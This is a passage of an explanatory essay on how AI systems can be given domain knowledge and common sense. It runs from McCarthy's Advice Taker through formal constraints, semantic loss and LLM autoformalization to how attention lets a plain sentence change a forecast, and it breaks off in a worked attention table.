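# Giving AI systems domain knowledge and common sense in plain language

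## Domain knowledge, common sense and the idea of telling a machine

Telling a machine what people know, as one would tell a new colleague, is among the oldest proposals in artificial intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy made it in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper he presented at a conference in Teddington, England, in November 1958 and published in 1959. *Programs with Common Sense* describes the Advice Taker, a program McCarthy had not yet written. A user would improve the program's behaviour "merely by making statements to it", and would need little or no knowledge of how it worked or what it already contained.

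McCarthy, though, meant formulas in a formal language, not statements in English. The language was most likely part of the predicate calculus, the branch of logic that deals with things, their properties and the relations between them. On *John McCarthy's Home Page* he later described the paper as probably the first on logical AI, meaning AI that keeps its information in memory as logic. A progress report by McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, his colleague at MIT, covers the Advice Taker together with a new programming language for symbolic expressions, which became Lisp. They planned to write the Advice Taker in this language, but it remained a proposal.

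McCarthy's long-term aim was programs that learn from experience. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the importance it gave to features of a position, but no program could discover an abstract principle of the game. McCarthy reasoned that a machine can discover an abstraction only if it can represent it in a fairly simple way, and that language was the only known way to express abstractions. So a program had to be able to take in what people told it before it could learn the same thing alone. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows.

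McCarthy's worked example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The example uses seventeen premises. Some give locations, such as at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home). Others record that one can walk within the home and drive within the county. One rule allows a drive only if the car is at the starting point and the person is at the car, and other rules join two actions into a plan. The conclusion is do(go(desk, car, walking)), which means "walk to your car". McCarthy thought a machine as good as a person at getting around could reasonably be expected to have all the premises in its memory already, except the goal and the man's present position.

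The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, thought the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". His main question was how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that matter to a problem. He also listed what the example ignored, including the time of the flight and the chance that a taxi might be cheaper. McCarthy replied that he had built the example to think about kinds of reasoning, and that general rules spare the machine from storing a separate sentence for every pair of places one can drive between. This was a fair answer about storage, but he had only a sketch of how the machine would select facts. In the sketch, the program starts from the goal and looks up the facts filed under it, then those filed under more and more general versions of it. He admitted that the sketch was incomplete.

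### Knowledge, instructions, examples and preferences

Domain knowledge is what people who know a field or a place know about it and would have to tell a newcomer. Commonsense knowledge is what people expect nearly everyone to know about everyday things and other people, and so rarely say. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) gives the examples that a dead person stays dead and that you must be near a thing to pick it up. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of ways to build existing knowledge into learning programs, makes much the same distinction between expert knowledge, which a group of specialists holds, and world knowledge, such as the fact that a bird has feathers and can fly. It treats the two as parts of a spectrum, which seems right. For example, people in a town where shops close on public holidays consider this common sense, but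 a visitor from a country where shops stay open would need to be told.

A statement is a piece of knowledge that somebody gives to a system in an ordinary sentence. A formal constraint is a piece of knowledge in logic, mathematics or code, with one fixed meaning that a program can check or enforce. McCarthy's premises were formal constraints, and so is the inequality v ≤ c, which means that nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum. A person who is told "a bird can fly" understands that there are exceptions, such as penguins, but as a formal constraint the same claim is false until somebody writes in the exceptions.

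Formality still has practical advantages. A developer can add a formal constraint to the loss function, the score that training lowers, so that breaking the rule raises the score. Von Rueden and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the more formal knowledge is, the more easily one can integrate it into machine learning. They were describing methods from before language models came into wide use, few of which could use a plain sentence.

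People also say useful things to machines that are not knowledge. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) show the differences using the example of someone learning to forage for mushrooms. An expert can tell the learner to pick a particular mushroom, or demonstrate by picking some while the learner watches. The learner can hold out two mushrooms and see which one the expert eats, which reveals a preference. Or the expert can describe the features that distinguish edible mushrooms from toxic ones, and the learner can use that description in woods the expert has never visited.

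Sumers and colleagues put numbers on the difference between instructing and describing. In their model each mushroom has features such as colour and spots, each feature has a value, and the reward for picking a mushroom is the sum of its features' values. A speaker who knows the values says one thing to a learner, who then makes H choices. The speaker weighs what the remark is worth as follows:

U = (1/H) × U(present) + (1 − 1/H) × U(future)

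Here U(present) is the learner's expected reward on the current patch of mushrooms, and U(future) is the expected reward on unseen patches. With H = 1 only the present patch counts, and in simulation a well-chosen instruction earned the highest average reward possible. As H grows the instruction becomes less useful, because the mushroom it names may not be there next time, while a description such as "blue is worth minus two" still helps. The simulated world is tiny, but the same point applies to any system that must act without someone there to direct it.

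McCarthy had come to a similar view after comparing declarative sentences, which describe a situation, with imperatives, which order an action. Imperatives run faster and assume no prior knowledge, but declaratives draw on what the machine already knows, and their order matters less, so the speaker can add an afterthought. *Teaching Perception* (2019), an attempt to build an Advice Taker that people change by talking to it, keeps the two separate. The program turns "Orange striped things are tigers" into a rule for deriving new facts, and it turns advice to check for stripes when identifying something into an operator that controls action.

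### The shopkeeper and the car wash

Suppose a shopkeeper uses a program that forecasts daily sales from past sales, and tells it that "sales fall on public holidays". This is domain knowledge in the form of a statement. "Take a fifth off the forecast for 1 May" would be an instruction, and the sales figures from last year's holidays would be examples. "I would rather run out of bread than throw it away" would be a preference, which affects how much to order but not how much the shop expects to sell. One test for knowledge is whether it can turn out to be false. The shopkeeper's statement would be false if the shop were next to a beach.

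To turn the shopkeeper's sentence into a formal constraint, somebody would have to write something like this: for every date on a given list, the forecast must be lower than the average forecast for the same weekday in the surrounding four weeks. The shopkeeper's sentence leaves open which holidays belong on the list, how much lower the forecast should be, and how to treat the day before, when people stock up. The shopkeeper may not know the answers.

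Human forecasters rely on knowledge of this kind all the time, and have traditionally had to encode it by hand, for instance as statistical assumptions in a model. Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Context is Key*, built a set of 71 forecasting tasks in which it comes as text instead. In one, the text explains that a cash machine will be out of reach for a certain period, so withdrawals will drop to zero, which nothing in the past figures could show. Their list of useful background also includes a stock shortage that limits future sales. The shopkeeper's sentence fits best under what they call intemporal information: facts about a process that do not change with time, including seasonal patterns too long for the available figures to reveal. They count a text as relevant only if it does not make forecasts worse on average. With H for the past figures, F for the future ones, C for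 the text and L for the error of a forecast,

E[L(P(F | H, C))] ≤ E[L(P(F | H))]

The other example comes from a Mastodon user who, in February 2026, asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. All four said to walk, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. That requirement is a hidden constraint, a condition that nobody states but that must hold for the plan to work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *The Model Says Walk* that walking is right if the errand is to buy a gift card at the same car wash. The missing knowledge is therefore closer to "a thing must be where you want it washed" than to "always drive to a car wash", and the assistant must also notice that it applies.

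McCarthy stated the condition in his driving rule explicitly because he was writing out everything the trip required. Jo connects the car wash question to the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how a program can work out what an action leaves unchanged without a list of every such thing. Bar-Hillel's worry about picking out the relevant facts seems to be a closer precursor to the car wash question.

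The commonsense gap is the difference between the everyday knowledge a task needs and the knowledge a machine uses to do it. The definition refers to what the machine uses because a machine may have a fact available and still answer as if it did not. The shopkeeper knows what the program is missing and can state it, while the person with the dirty car has no idea that anything is missing.

### Context and weights

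A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers start with a large network of numbers, called weights, and run an enormous amount of text through it. At each point, the program predicts the next piece of text, a word or part of one, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed. To answer a question, the program computes probabilities for the next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chat assistants are trained further so that a likely continuation of a question is a helpful reply.

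The context is the text the model has when it answers, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) includes an example that would suit the shopkeeper. It first tells the model that it is an expert forecaster, then lists the whole series of dates and values, repeats the latest sixteen time steps with written notes beside them, and ends with the dates to forecast and an instruction to output only numbers. Each prediction depends on both the context and the model's weights. An operation called attention weighs the earlier pieces of text against one another, so a note can affect the numbers that follow.

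In-context learning changes a model's behaviour through its context, without changing its weights. Finetuning trains an already trained model further, which changes its weights. So the shopkeeper could type the sentence about holidays into the context of every forecast, or have somebody finetune the model on many past holidays.

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, used context and finetuning together. They started from the Advice Taker and the difficulty of writing knowledge formally, and put the facts and rules in English. For example, given that Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, the model had to decide whether Bob is green. After finetuning on tens of thousands of such puzzles, it answered new ones with 99 per cent accuracy. Since the facts and rules changed from puzzle to puzzle, the model could not have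 stored the right ones in its weights beforehand. It had to read them from the context, and finetuning taught it to apply them. Computer templates produced most of this English, which is far from everyday speech, but a model trained and tested on versions that people had reworded still scored 98 per cent.

*TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case like the shopkeeper's, a sales forecasting system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that accepts plans and practical experience as typed notes. One example note schedules the lead-in to a promotion for days 4 to 8 and the main campaign for days 9 to 15, with demand expected to rise during the lead-in and fall after the campaign. A small language model turns the note into numbers. The forecasting network relates these to the product's sales history and uses the result to forecast each future day. Revising the note changes the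 forecast without changing the weights. But the size of the change depends on the weights, because the system learned from past sales how such descriptions relate to what people then bought.

Han and colleagues also ran the forecaster without its text component. The full system's daily accuracy at JD's distribution centres was 19.44 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the original deep learning model's; without the text component, the advantage was 18.02 per cent. The gain from text is modest, and it covers all the text the system reads, including background descriptions, so it does not isolate the value of staff notes.

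People who want to give machines domain knowledge and common sense disagree about what form the knowledge should take. Some, like McCarthy, would formalise it so that a program can check it. The expert systems of the 1980s, which reasoned from specialists' rules, took this approach, but according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), extracting and formalising the experts' knowledge was difficult, expensive and slow. Others would state it in ordinary language, the form in which most explicit human knowledge already exists. Others would rely on training data, expecting a model that has read enough to have learned, without being told, that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. And some doubt that common sense can be stated at all. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* partly agrees with them, arguing that AI research has concentrated on knowledge and neglected other things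 on which common sense depends. Much of the disagreement depends on questions that experiments can address: whether models act on what people tell them, whether a model that tells its user to walk to the car wash lacks the everyday fact or fails to use it, whether knowledge that a model is told lasts beyond the conversation, and what a home assistant would still need.

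## The case for formal statements, written by hand or translated from language

A formal constraint specifies in advance what the shopkeeper's sentence about holidays leaves open, and most of the case for formal knowledge follows from this. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) gives the example of a program that labels pictures of animals. Its developers supply three rules: every shark is a fish, every trout is a fish, and no shark is a trout. Each rule has the same meaning for every reader and in every program.

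The developers can also check what the rules imply. If a picture has the label "shark" but not "fish", a program can detect the mistake from the labels alone. If somebody adds a rule that no fish is a shark, a solver (a program that searches for ways to satisfy a set of constraints) will find that nothing can be a shark any more.

A program can refuse any answer that breaks a rule, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. Giunchiglia and colleagues expect writing down requirements to become a standard step in building machine learning models, as it is for other software. Rules are also easy to withdraw if the system looks them up each time it answers, because a rule has no further effect once a developer deletes it. A rule that has already shaped a network's weights is harder to withdraw, because the developer has to train the network again.

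### Expert systems and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

None of this helps until somebody has written the knowledge down. With expert systems, people tried to do this by hand, one speciality at a time. A typical system had a set of if-then rules and a separate program that chained them together.

Someone other than the expert usually wrote the rules. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described the knowledge engineer, a new kind of professional who applied AI research tools to problems that required experts' knowledge. He cited systems that already performed at expert level in scientific and medical inference, but he treated acquiring knowledge as a separate technical problem from representing and using it.

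Acquiring the knowledge proved to be the bottleneck. Knowledge engineers had to interview or test experts, then find a compact way to represent what the experts understood. *Learning Linear Causal Models* calls these difficulties the "knowledge bottleneck", a term it traces to Feigenbaum, and adds that many tasks have no human experts to interview. By 1986 the problem had become a research field, and a workshop on knowledge acquisition planned for some 40 specialists received about 120 papers. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, warned that publicity had raised unrealistic expectations of expert systems. Cyc took on the far larger job of writing down common sense in a similar way.

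Some researchers tried to reduce the need for perfect rules. In 1989 Jude Shavlik and Geoffrey Towell built KBANN, which turned a set of rules into a neural network. As Giunchiglia and colleagues describe it, the facts that support a conclusion became the network's inputs, intermediate conclusions became its hidden units, and final conclusions became its outputs. KBANN then added spare units, changed all the weights slightly and trained the network on examples, which could correct the original rules.

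### How a constraint enters a learning system

Today developers more often leave the network's structure alone and add a penalty to its loss. Suppose somebody decides that the shopkeeper's sentence means that a holiday forecast should be at least a fifth below the forecast for a comparable ordinary day. The training procedure then tries to lower

forecasting error + λ · max(0, f(holiday) − 0.8 · f(ordinary))²

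Here f(holiday) and f(ordinary) are the two forecasts, and λ sets how much the rule matters compared with accuracy. If f(holiday) is 95 and f(ordinary) is 100, the rule allows a holiday forecast of at most 80. The forecast is 15 too high, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 15² = 22.5. If the holiday forecast were 80 or less, the penalty would be zero.

The penalty moves the forecast toward the rule, but the data still influence it. Suppose the shop is next to a beach and really sells 95 on the holiday. If the forecasting error is the squared difference from 95, and the ordinary forecast stays at 100, the total is lowest at a holiday forecast of about 93.6. Raising λ to 10 lowers this to about 81.4, and no finite λ brings it to 80. Training can also satisfy the rule in a way the shopkeeper did not intend, by leaving the holiday forecast at 95 and raising the ordinary one to 118.75.

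The holiday rule compares two numbers, so its penalty is easy to write. Rules about labels need more work, because "exactly one of these labels is true" is either satisfied or broken, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed one that works for any constraint in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". They treat each of the network's outputs as the probability that one label is true, and ask how likely it is that labels drawn independently with these probabilities would satisfy the constraint. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

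L(α, p) ∝ −log Σ (over every x that satisfies α) Π (labels true in x) pᵢ · Π (labels false in x) (1 − pᵢ)

In this formula, α is the constraint, p is the list of probabilities, and x is one way of making each label true or false.

Suppose a network labels each day in the shop as quiet, normal or busy, and exactly one label should hold. It gives the labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance of drawing only "quiet" is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336. For only "normal" it is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096, and for only "busy" it is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056. These add up to 0.488, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that sum, about 0.72. The loss would be zero if the network gave one label a probability of 1 and the other two a probability of 0.

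Developers multiply the semantic loss by a weight and add it to the loss they already use. Xu and colleagues proved that logically equivalent constraints always have the same semantic loss. They contrast this with methods based on fuzzy logic, which replace true and false with degrees of truth and can give different results when the same constraint is written differently.

Semantic loss is most useful when labelled examples are scarce, because computing it requires no labels. Xu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with labels for only 100 of the training images. The network classified 78.5 per cent of the test images correctly without semantic loss and 98.4 per cent with it. A simpler penalty that only encourages confident predictions reached 96.3 per cent, so most of the gain seems to come from confidence rather than the exact form of the constraint. When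 the network had all the labels, semantic loss made almost no difference.

Any single label satisfies the constraint "exactly one", whether or not it is correct, so a network that confidently labels every quiet day "busy" has a semantic loss of zero. Neither penalty guarantees that the trained system will obey the rule on new cases. Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues note in *GLUECons*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, that constraints applied only during training can make violations much rarer but cannot rule them out.

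To rule out forbidden combinations, a developer has to apply the constraint to the output itself. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a semantic probabilistic layer on top of a network. The layer sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. In the shop example, it would divide 0.336, 0.096 and 0.056 by 0.488, giving about 0.69 for quiet, 0.20 for normal and 0.11 for busy, and nothing for any other combination. This guarantees that the system obeys the rule, so if the rule is wrong, the system can never give a correct answer that the rule forbids.

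### From a sentence to a formula

One objection to formal statements is that the people who have the knowledge rarely write logic, and even programmers find it slow. DomiKnowS, a software library for combining neural networks with logical constraints, has its own syntax for concepts, relations and rules. In *Prompt2DeModel* (Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues, 2024), five volunteers took an hour on average to write these by hand, with the documentation and examples in front of them. Another five took 20 minutes by describing their tasks in English to a language model, which wrote the code.

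Two years later, Nafar, Chigurupati and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Programming*, gave a newer version to nine people, five of whom had never used DomiKnowS. The participants finished most of the complete programs in about 10 to 15 minutes, whereas the hour in the earlier study had covered only the concepts and rules. The tasks were standard machine learning exercises, such as predicting a review's star rating. The studies therefore show how much programming time a language model saves, but they show less about how hard it is to get the knowledge out of an expert.

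Bortolotti and colleagues tested the whole route from a sentence to a working predictor. The user supplies a description of the rule and a list of variables, each with a name and a meaning. For a self-driving car the variables might be green (the traffic light is green), clear (the road is clear) and forward (the car moves forward). The language model writes a formula:

(green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward

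A program converts this into a standard form, in this case "not green, or not clear, or forward". If the formula contains a syntax error, the model receives the error message and tries again. A compiler then turns the formula into a circuit of sums and products that can efficiently add up the probabilities of all the permitted combinations. The developer uses the circuit either as a layer on top of the network or to compute a semantic loss. Of the eight combinations of the three variables, the layer excludes only the one in which the light is green, the road is clear and the car does not move.

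The meaning has shifted even in this small example. Bortolotti and colleagues explain that the car *can* move forward when the light is green and the road is clear, but the formula requires it to move. A driver who waits at a green light for a passenger to get in would violate the formula.

One study tested 11 open-weight language models on 18 tasks, including sudoku, traffic scenes and people's rankings of sushi. It compared each generated formula with an expert's using an F1 score, computed from the number of combinations of values that both formulas allow and the number that only one allows. The score is 1 when the two formulas allow exactly the same combinations and 0 when they have none in common. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.786, and the worst averaged 0.040. Averaged over models, formulas written in Python with the constraint library CPMpy scored 0.575, while formulas written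 out in words scored 0.331.

Detailed descriptions from the user also raised the average score from 0.330 to 0.455. So part of the old bottleneck remains, since users who can state a rule precisely get better formulas.

The ultimate test of a formula is how well the resulting predictor works. Bortolotti and colleagues trained predictors with the formulas that three of the models had written under the best settings. The gpt-oss-120b model wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of these were exactly equivalent to the expert's. Predictors trained with its formulas had F1 scores that were on average less than 0.03 below those of predictors trained with the expert's. Some scores were as much as 0.09 lower even where the two formulas were equivalent, so the translations cannot explain the whole difference. Of the two smaller models, one failed to write a usable formula for six tasks and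 the other for seven.

Whether a formula was too loose or too strict mattered more than how far off it was. On a path-finding task, two of the models wrote a formula that was too loose and allowed 1.75 times as many combinations as it should have. The predictors lost at most 0.03, because they could still learn from the examples which of the extra combinations never occur. On a logic task, the smallest model wrote a formula that was too strict and allowed only 2 per cent of the valid combinations, and its predictor lost 0.11. Training cannot restore an answer to which the layer assigns zero probability. Someone unsure how to word a rule would therefore do better to make it too loose than too strict.

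The models had a large advantage in these results, because Bortolotti and colleagues gave them the variables. In practice, somebody must also decide what the sentence is about. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) argues that any translation into first-order logic (the predicate calculus McCarthy had in mind) depends on a chosen vocabulary, the intended meaning of each term, and a background theory. For the shopkeeper, "holiday" could be a property of a date, or of a date in a particular town. A formula that uses the first will give wrong answers if the shopkeeper opens a second branch in a region with different holidays.

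### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

A computer can easily check that a formula is well formed, but the formula may still mean something different from the sentence it came from. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) demonstrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is closed and bounded.) Three versions of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, all pass Lean's check that they are well formed.

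One version is faithful to the theorem. Another leaves out the condition that the set must contain at least one point, which makes it false, because a function on the empty set has no maximum. The third changes the order of two phrases. The theorem requires a single point where the function is at least as large as at every other point, but the third version only requires that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true because a point can be compared with itself, so a correct proof of it would not help prove the theorem.

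*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula sound if it allows only what the user intended, and complete if it allows everything the user intended. The overly strict formula for the logic task was sound but incomplete, and the overly permissive one for path-finding was complete but unsound. A program can detect both faults when it has an expert's formula to compare against, as in those experiments. Normally no such formula exists, and a program cannot compare a formula directly with the user's intention.

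Ishay and Lee (2025) show how often such faults occur in longer translations. Their system, *LLM+AL*, deals with puzzles about actions, many of them variations on the missionaries and cannibals problem. In the basic version, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy proposed the variations in 1998 to test whether a program could handle a new circumstance, such as a boat that leaks or a missionary who can walk on water.

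In LLM+AL a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, first names the objects and actions in the puzzle. It then writes down the relevant knowledge in English, including commonsense knowledge that the puzzle leaves out, for example that crossing in a vessel changes the vessel's location. Next it translates each sentence into an action language, a formal language for describing what actions do and when they are possible:

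cross(V) causes loc(V) = Loc if going(V) = Loc

A reasoning program uses these rules to search for a plan. The language model then revises its work using any error messages and small test questions it writes, such as whether an overloaded boat can cross. It compares the reasoning program's answers to these questions with the answers it expects.

Before revision, 7 of the 30 programs ran and 5 gave the right answer. After revision, 26 ran and 15 gave the right answer, so 11 ran without error but did not solve the puzzle. Ishay and Lee found 42 remaining faults, 25 of them in the rules. Of those 25, 12 were necessary rules that the model had left out, five were restrictions that the puzzle did not contain, and eight misstated something in the puzzle. In one puzzle, only one missionary and one cannibal can row, and the model added a rule that the two rowers may not be in the boat together. In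 another, the cannibals stay harmless as long as a strong missionary is rowing, but the model wrote the usual rule about numbers and left out the exception.

People repaired the failed programs with an average of 3.1 corrections for the missionaries puzzles and 2.2 for the others, but 50 rounds of corrections did not help ChatGPT-4 when it answered directly in English. This is good evidence that formal rules are easier to repair. The evidence that translation helps without human repair is weaker. On its own, o1-preview solved 12 of the 30 puzzles, and adding translation and the reasoning program solved only three more. These models date from 2024, so we can infer little from the comparison about how current models would do alone. Whichever model is used, the reasoning program has the advantage that it can establish that no plan exists up to a given length, whereas o1-preview labeled five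 solvable puzzles impossible.

Some researchers try to catch mistranslations automatically. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a method that translates a sentence into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. In its tests, rules that failed the check had drifted from their original meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed, as measured by a program that compares the meanings of sentences. But a consistent misreading will pass. If the model takes "public holidays" to mean national holidays only, its English version will probably mention national holidays, and the second formula will match the first.

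Sometimes a sentence has no correct formula. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists ways models mistranslate, such as handling only the common cases or forgetting part of a sentence, and adds that an ambiguous sentence may not correspond to any single formal concept. In such cases, a failed translation can still be useful if it prompts somebody to ask the speaker what they meant.

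In a company the natural safeguard is a person who checks each translation. Patwardhan, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval and Augmentation of Domain Knowledge for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing*, designed a system around such a person. It lets people put questions to a database in English, which a language model turns into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Real databases are full of private conventions. In one, a column called A12 holds the unemployment rate for 1995. An expert who knows this writes it down as a sentence, and a language model turns the sentence into a phrase linked to a piece of code:

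'unemployment ratio of year 1995' refers to district.A12

A database administrator may correct the result before the system stores it. When a user asks a question, the system compares parts of the question with the stored phrases and puts the closest matches into the context of the model that writes the SQL.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested this on 11 databases. They simulated the experts by storing, for each database, the hints that came with half of the benchmark's questions. The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-3.5, now an old model, answered correctly. "Covered" questions are those whose hints were stored.

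| What the model received | Covered questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| No domain knowledge | 32.2 | 29.7 |
| Matching sentences in plain English | 38.3 | 34.8 |
| Matching translations by a language model | 43.6 | 32.4 |
| Matching translations after an administrator's check | 47.5 | 39.5 |

When the stored knowledge covered a question, translating it into code helped even without a check. For other questions, unchecked translations did worse than the experts' plain sentences, and only checked translations did better. A plausible reason is that the stored knowledge was only partly relevant to these questions, so the model was less able to work around a mistake in it. The system also does not enforce the translated knowledge. It gives the model pieces of code as hints in its context, and the model sometimes received the right ones and still wrote the wrong query.

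A formal statement can also have a fixed meaning and still be false. One of the benchmark's hints defines the youngest patient as the one with the minimum year of birth, so a query that follows it will always return the oldest patient. Anyone who can read the code can easily spot this error, but many medical experts cannot read it. The administrator can, but may not know enough medicine to notice a subtler mistake. Language models have made formal knowledge much quicker to write, and a good part of the bottleneck has moved to checking it, which requires someone who understands both the field and the formula.

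### Knowledge that has no crisp form

The holiday penalty needed the number 0.8, which the shopkeeper never mentioned. Experts often know the direction of an effect and roughly what it depends on, but could not give a number for it. A strict rule would force them to invent one. One alternative is to take the form of the rule from the expert's words and the numbers from data.

*Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2025) does this for behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to act by copying demonstrations. An expert describes a strategy in English. The language model GPT-4o lists the quantities the description mentions, works out which depend on which and whether an increase in one raises or lowers the other, and writes the result as a small network in code. Training on the demonstrations then tunes the network's numbers.

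For a car racing game, the description said that steering should shrink towards zero as speed approaches 1, the top of the scale. The model turned this into

steering = w × (target heading − current heading) × (1 − speed)

At a speed of 0.2 the car makes 80 per cent of the correction it would make at a standstill, and at 0.9 it makes 10 per cent. Training finds w from the demonstrations, so the expert never has to supply it. An ordinary network trained on the same two demonstrations oversteered and lost control. The demonstrations showed how to steer at speed only implicitly, and two were too few for the network to learn it.

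In a second game, where the program has to land a spacecraft on the moon, the structured network had only 15 adjustable numbers. Its rate of safe landings was over 20 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary network of similar size, and over 7 points higher than that of one with 25 times as many numbers. After ten demonstrations it succeeded 89 per cent of the time, as often as the program it was copying. Code that a researcher wrote from the same description did about as well, so the language model's translation doesn't seem to have hurt performance. But the model's rough starting values, which reflected whether each quantity raised or lowered another, did matter. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with random ones, the success rate fell to 70 per cent.

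Conditions were favourable for the moon landing because the researchers were describing a strategy that already existed as a program, so every part of it had a precise form. Zhu and colleagues expect more trouble with nuanced knowledge, such as how to move politely through a crowd, and they doubt that experts can give exhaustive instructions in one go. The shopkeeper's case looks easier, because the holiday forecast could be the ordinary forecast multiplied by (1 − d), where d is a number between 0 and 1 learned from past holidays.

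Some knowledge is vaguer still and amounts to a hunch about which facts matter. Statisticians handle hunches with priors, which tilt a model towards some conclusions before it sees the data. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, present a system called Statsformer that gets its priors from a language model. The model reads the name of each feature in a dataset, such as a gene or a customer's age, and scores how relevant it is likely to be. In one version, Statsformer turns a score v into a penalty weight

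w = (v + ε)^(−α)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The larger the weight, the more it costs the predictor to rely on that feature. With α = 1, a feature with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of about 1.1 and one with a score of 0.1 gets about 10, so the predictor needs much stronger evidence before it uses the second. With α = 0 both weights are 1, and the scores have no effect.

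Statsformer uses the training data to check whether the scores help. It splits the data into parts and trains many predictors with different values of α, leaving out one part each time. It then tests each predictor on the part left out and uses the results to weight the predictors in a combined prediction. Because some of the predictors ignore the scores, Zhang and colleagues could prove that bad scores cannot make the result worse than it would be without them, apart from a statistical error that shrinks with more data.

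The average reduction in error from adding the scores ranged from zero on one dataset to 25.9 per cent on a leukaemia dataset with 1,000 features and only 189 cases. When Zhang and colleagues inverted the scores to favour irrelevant features, the system did about as well as with no scores. Penalty terms and strict layers offer no such protection against a wrong rule, because both apply it with whatever force the developer chose.

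A language model supplied the scores in these experiments, so they don't show that Statsformer can use what a particular person knows. An expert could supply the scores instead, but the protection depends on having data to test them. For example, a shopkeeper may know that the street outside will close for repairs next month, for the first time in twenty years. The sales figures then contain no earlier closures for the system to check this against.

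## The case for plain words: how an attention-based model uses a sentence

The shopkeeper can describe next month's street closure in one sentence. People who favour plain words want machines to take in most knowledge this way. The idea is older than language models, though earlier systems needed special machinery to turn each sentence into a form a program could use.

### Learning from sentences before language models

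In 2011 S. R. K. Branavan, David Silver and Regina Barzilay gave a program the official manual of the strategy game Civilization II. The program chose moves by simulating many games from the current position. A small neural network picked the sentence in the manual that seemed most relevant to the position, predicted which of its words described an action and which a situation, and used them to estimate how good each move was. The program learned which sentences to use from the scores of the simulated games. With the manual, it beat the game's built-in opponent far more often than without it.

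BabbleLabble, which Braden Hancock and colleagues presented in 2018, used sentences to reduce labelling work. A person who marked two people in a news text as married would also explain why, for example because the words "his wife" came just before the second name. A parser turned the explanation into a small program that could label thousands of other texts. Some of these labels were wrong, so the system combined the labels from many programs before using them to train a classifier. People could train a classifier to a given accuracy 5 to 100 times faster by giving explanations than by labelling alone.

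In 2020, Clark and colleagues dropped the parser and put their English facts and rules straight into a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They still had to finetune it first. Today's chat assistants accept a new sentence without finetuning for the task.

### From a sentence to a different forecast

Suppose the context contains "Sales fall on public holidays", then a list of sales figures, then a request for a forecast for 1 May. The model's weights are fixed, so the sentence about holidays can affect the forecast only through the computation the model runs on its context.

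The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and takes account of the token's position. It then multiplies each vector by three tables of weights to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how well the two match. The value is the information that passes from the second token to the first if they match.

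*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, gives the whole operation in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ multiplies every query by every key, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives one score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

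weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

We can work through one query by hand, using vectors of four entries. The query, (2, 0, 0, 0), belongs to the last token before the forecast. The context has only three other tokens, which keeps the sum short.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Score (divided by √4) | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sales | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
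| fall | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| holidays | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.79 |

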